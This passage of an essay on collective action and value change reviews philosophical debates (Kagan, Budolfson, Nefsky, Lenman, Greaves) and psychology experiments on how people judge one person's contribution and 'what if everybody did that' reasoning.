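In the $5,000 example, every contribution averts the same amount of drift, but in reality many contributions may do nothing. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that this needn't matter. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens every time he sells 25. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the next order, in which case 25 more chickens die. On average, her purchase therefore kills one chicken, although it will probably kill none.

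Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 that real supply chains have buffers that absorb small changes in demand. A butcher may throw away unsold chickens every week and change his order only if sales fall a long way. If a shopper knows that sales are nowhere near that point, her chance of affecting the order may be far less than one in 25. Steven McMullen and Matthew Halteman defended the expected-value approach in an article published the same year. If a million people giving up chicken would save a million chickens, they save an average of one each, wherever the buffers are. So the dispute is largely about how much a shopper knows. The average is a fair estimate if she has no idea how close the butcher is to changing his order, but it is too high if she knows he is far from it.

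Values seem to have buffers too. A law against Sunday opening may stay in force as support for it falls from 90 to 70 per cent. In the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, minorities below the tipping point had almost no effect. Someone who joins a tiny movement may know that her joining won't bring it to the tipping point.

But a buffer may delay the benefit of an action without destroying it if the action's effects last. When a shopper leaves a chicken on the shelf, the butcher throws it away and starts again next week, but a person who turns against a norm for good still opposes it when the next person joins her. Suppose that the norm will change once ten million people oppose it, that 100,000 join them every year, and that the change will be worth $100 a year to each of 100 million people. One more opponent brings the change forward by about five minutes. Since the change is worth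 $10 billion a year in total, those five minutes are worth about $100,000. Even if the movement has only a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten million, the expected benefit of her joining it is about $10,000.

Julia Nefsky made a different objection to Kagan in 2011. Kagan assumes that if many acts together change the outcome, at least one of them must make a difference to it. Nefsky argues that this doesn't follow, because some outcomes have no sharp boundary. If a country becomes intolerant as millions of people become slightly less kind to foreigners, there may be no single unkind act that turned it from tolerant to intolerant.

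In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that people can have a reason to act even when their acts make no difference. An act can help to bring about an outcome as long as the outcome might still fail to happen for lack of such acts. So someone who is kind to a foreigner can help to keep their own country tolerant, even if it would have been just as tolerant without them. But they can't help if enough people are certain to be kind, or if the country will become intolerant however kind people are.

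Nefsky's test seems closer to how people think about contributing to a cause, but it is hard to tell from it how much they should give up. Kagan's method lets a woman compare the expected benefit of giving $20 to a campaign with that of giving $20 to a hospital, but an act that helps without making a difference has no expected benefit to compare.

Philosophers still disagree about which approach works. *The psychological basis of collective action* says that Nefsky and Budolfson have shown serious problems with the claim that each contribution makes a difference. It proposes instead to change the situation so that each person's act would make a difference. People who follow their own reasons would then no longer produce a bad result together.

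### Effects that nobody can foresee

James Lenman raised a broader doubt in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in southern Germany, a century before Christ, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman thinks many ordinary acts have vast effects like this, because they influence who meets whom and therefore who is born. People can foresee only a tiny part of an act's effects, so he doubts that they can judge it by its consequences.

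An unselfish person can't avoid the problem by assuming that her influence on values fades, because her actions may have other effects that last. If half of that influence survives each generation, its effects after the first ten generations add less than $10 to her $10,000. But if two people miss their train because of a meeting she holds about Sunday closing, and they fall in love, their descendants may still be affecting the world in a thousand years.

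Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that much of this uncertainty is harmless. If a meeting is just as likely to lead to a future tyrant as to prevent one, the two possibilities cancel out when the organizer calculates the expected outcome. They make the actual result more uncertain, but give her no reason to hold the meeting or cancel it. She can base her decision on the effects she has evidence about.

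Greaves thinks the serious difficulty arises when there is evidence on both sides and no clear way to weigh it. An anti-malaria charity saves children's lives, but it may also change the size of the population, with good and bad effects long afterwards. These effects aren't random in the way that missing a train is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

Most attempts to change values are probably like this. Suppose a woman campaigns to make divorce easier. She might free people from miserable marriages, lower the birth rate, make young people more careful about whom they marry, and provoke a religious revival. If she thinks her chance of being right is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, but can't say where, the expected value of her $20 contribution is somewhere between a loss of $2,000 and a gain of $2,000, so she doesn't know whether to support the campaign, oppose it or leave it alone.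 She would be more confident about some causes, such as preventing a return to slavery, because the harm is so severe and so many moral views condemn it.

### How people judge what one person can do

People who want to help may still underestimate how much good they can do. In nine experiments reported in *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems*, Lewis, Srna and colleagues (2024) found that people often thought an action was worthwhile for a large group but not for one person, even when the expected ratio of costs to benefits was the same. They conclude that even very altruistic people may make collective problems worse by mistake.

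*Does One Person Make a Difference?*, which appears to report a later stage of the same research, describes 13 experiments with 8,402 participants. People might think, for example, that cleaner air would justify the inconvenience of walking to work if 10,000 people did it, but not if one person did. Suppose walking is a $5 inconvenience to each walker and improves the air by an amount worth $8 to everyone combined. The benefit then exceeds the inconvenience whether 10,000 people walk ($80,000 against $50,000) or only one does ($8 against $5).

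There could be good reason to judge the group differently, since 10,000 walkers might start a fashion or persuade the city to build pavements. The researchers therefore designed scenarios to limit such reasons, including some in which each extra person did less good than the one before. People still favoured action by the larger group. The researchers suggest that people compare the social benefit of one person's action with the whole problem, so it seems like nothing, but don't compare her inconvenience with anything so large.

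The pattern also appeared among children, elected policymakers, and lawyers and judges. In some experiments, participants made real decisions about money, but the money was for other participants to spend. So these results show how people judge others' sacrifices, which may differ from how they judge their own.

People sometimes make moral judgements by asking what would happen if everybody did the same, without estimating one person's effect. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a story about twenty holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches more fish. It does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. A man called John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

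In one version, nobody else wants to use the hook. In the other, all nineteen would like to use it but hold back to protect the fish. John does no harm in either version, but 76 per cent of participants found his use of the hook acceptable in the first and only 44 per cent did in the second. In another experiment, everyone in the story would like to use the hook but keeps to traditional fishing on principle. There, 93 per cent approved of John using it if the fish would be safe no matter how many people used it, and 51 per cent approved if heavy use would wipe out the fish.

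Levine and colleagues think people judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, rather than if everyone did it. By the second test, it would be wrong to become a dentist, since a society of only dentists would collapse.

Many people didn't reason this way. When participants judged the story repeatedly, with different numbers of holidaymakers interested in the hook, 55 per cent always approved and 18 per cent always disapproved. The remaining 27 per cent changed their answers roughly as the theory predicts. The researchers had also excluded people who failed questions about the story, including 394 of the 1,000 in the first comparison. Children aged four to eleven judged similar stories, such as one about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path. Of the 180 who judged two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed in the direction the theory predicts,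 and 11 in the opposite direction.

Asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same might restrain people in cases where adding up the effects of their own actions wouldn't. A shopkeeper who opens on Sunday in a quiet town may harm nobody, but if everyone who would like to open felt free to, the day of rest would disappear. She might keep her shop closed for that reason, even if she knew the others would stay closed anyway.

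Asking "What if everybody did that?" doesn't help an unselfish person decide whether the day of rest is worth keeping. Someone who thinks Sunday closing is oppressive can imagine everybody opening and be delighted. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* compares asking this question to working out what all the members of a community could agree to. People whose values have drifted apart may not find anything they could all agree to.

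### Whether people aim at what is good

Unselfish people also differ in what they would do if they found out they were wrong. Forethought's essay distinguishes between wanting to do a particular thing one believes is good and wanting to do whatever is good. A campaigner of the first kind may devote her life to keeping Sunday special and carry on even if she learns that it makes most people miserable. A campaigner of the second kind would change her mind, so only she has much use for evidence about which direction of change is better.

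According to the essay, most people are unlikely to come to agree on what is good and be motivated to pursue it. People with very different views agree today that health and wealth are good, but this may be because both are useful for almost any purpose. People also adopt the views of those around them to avoid trouble. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

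According to the essay, people also haven't reflected on their values very much, and their values may move further apart as they do. Two people who set off from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. In the essay's view, superintelligent AI advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic, and could reason about ethics better than people do. But people who began with different values might still reach different conclusions, or might not want to act on what they learned.

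Unselfish people may matter most when the victims can't speak for themselves. The essay's example is chickens, of which people kill about 200 million a day. Nobody has the kind of selfish reason to take up their cause that Elizabeth Freeman had to take up her own. A person with little influence may therefore do more good here than in a dispute where both sides already have many supporters.

Forethought is more hopeful that people with different aims will bargain than that everyone will come to share the same aims. The woman who wants to spend $20 resisting a drift and the man who wants to spend $20 speeding it up could agree to give the $40 to a hospital instead. Each would expect this to do more good than letting their contributions cancel out, though neither of them would affect the drift.
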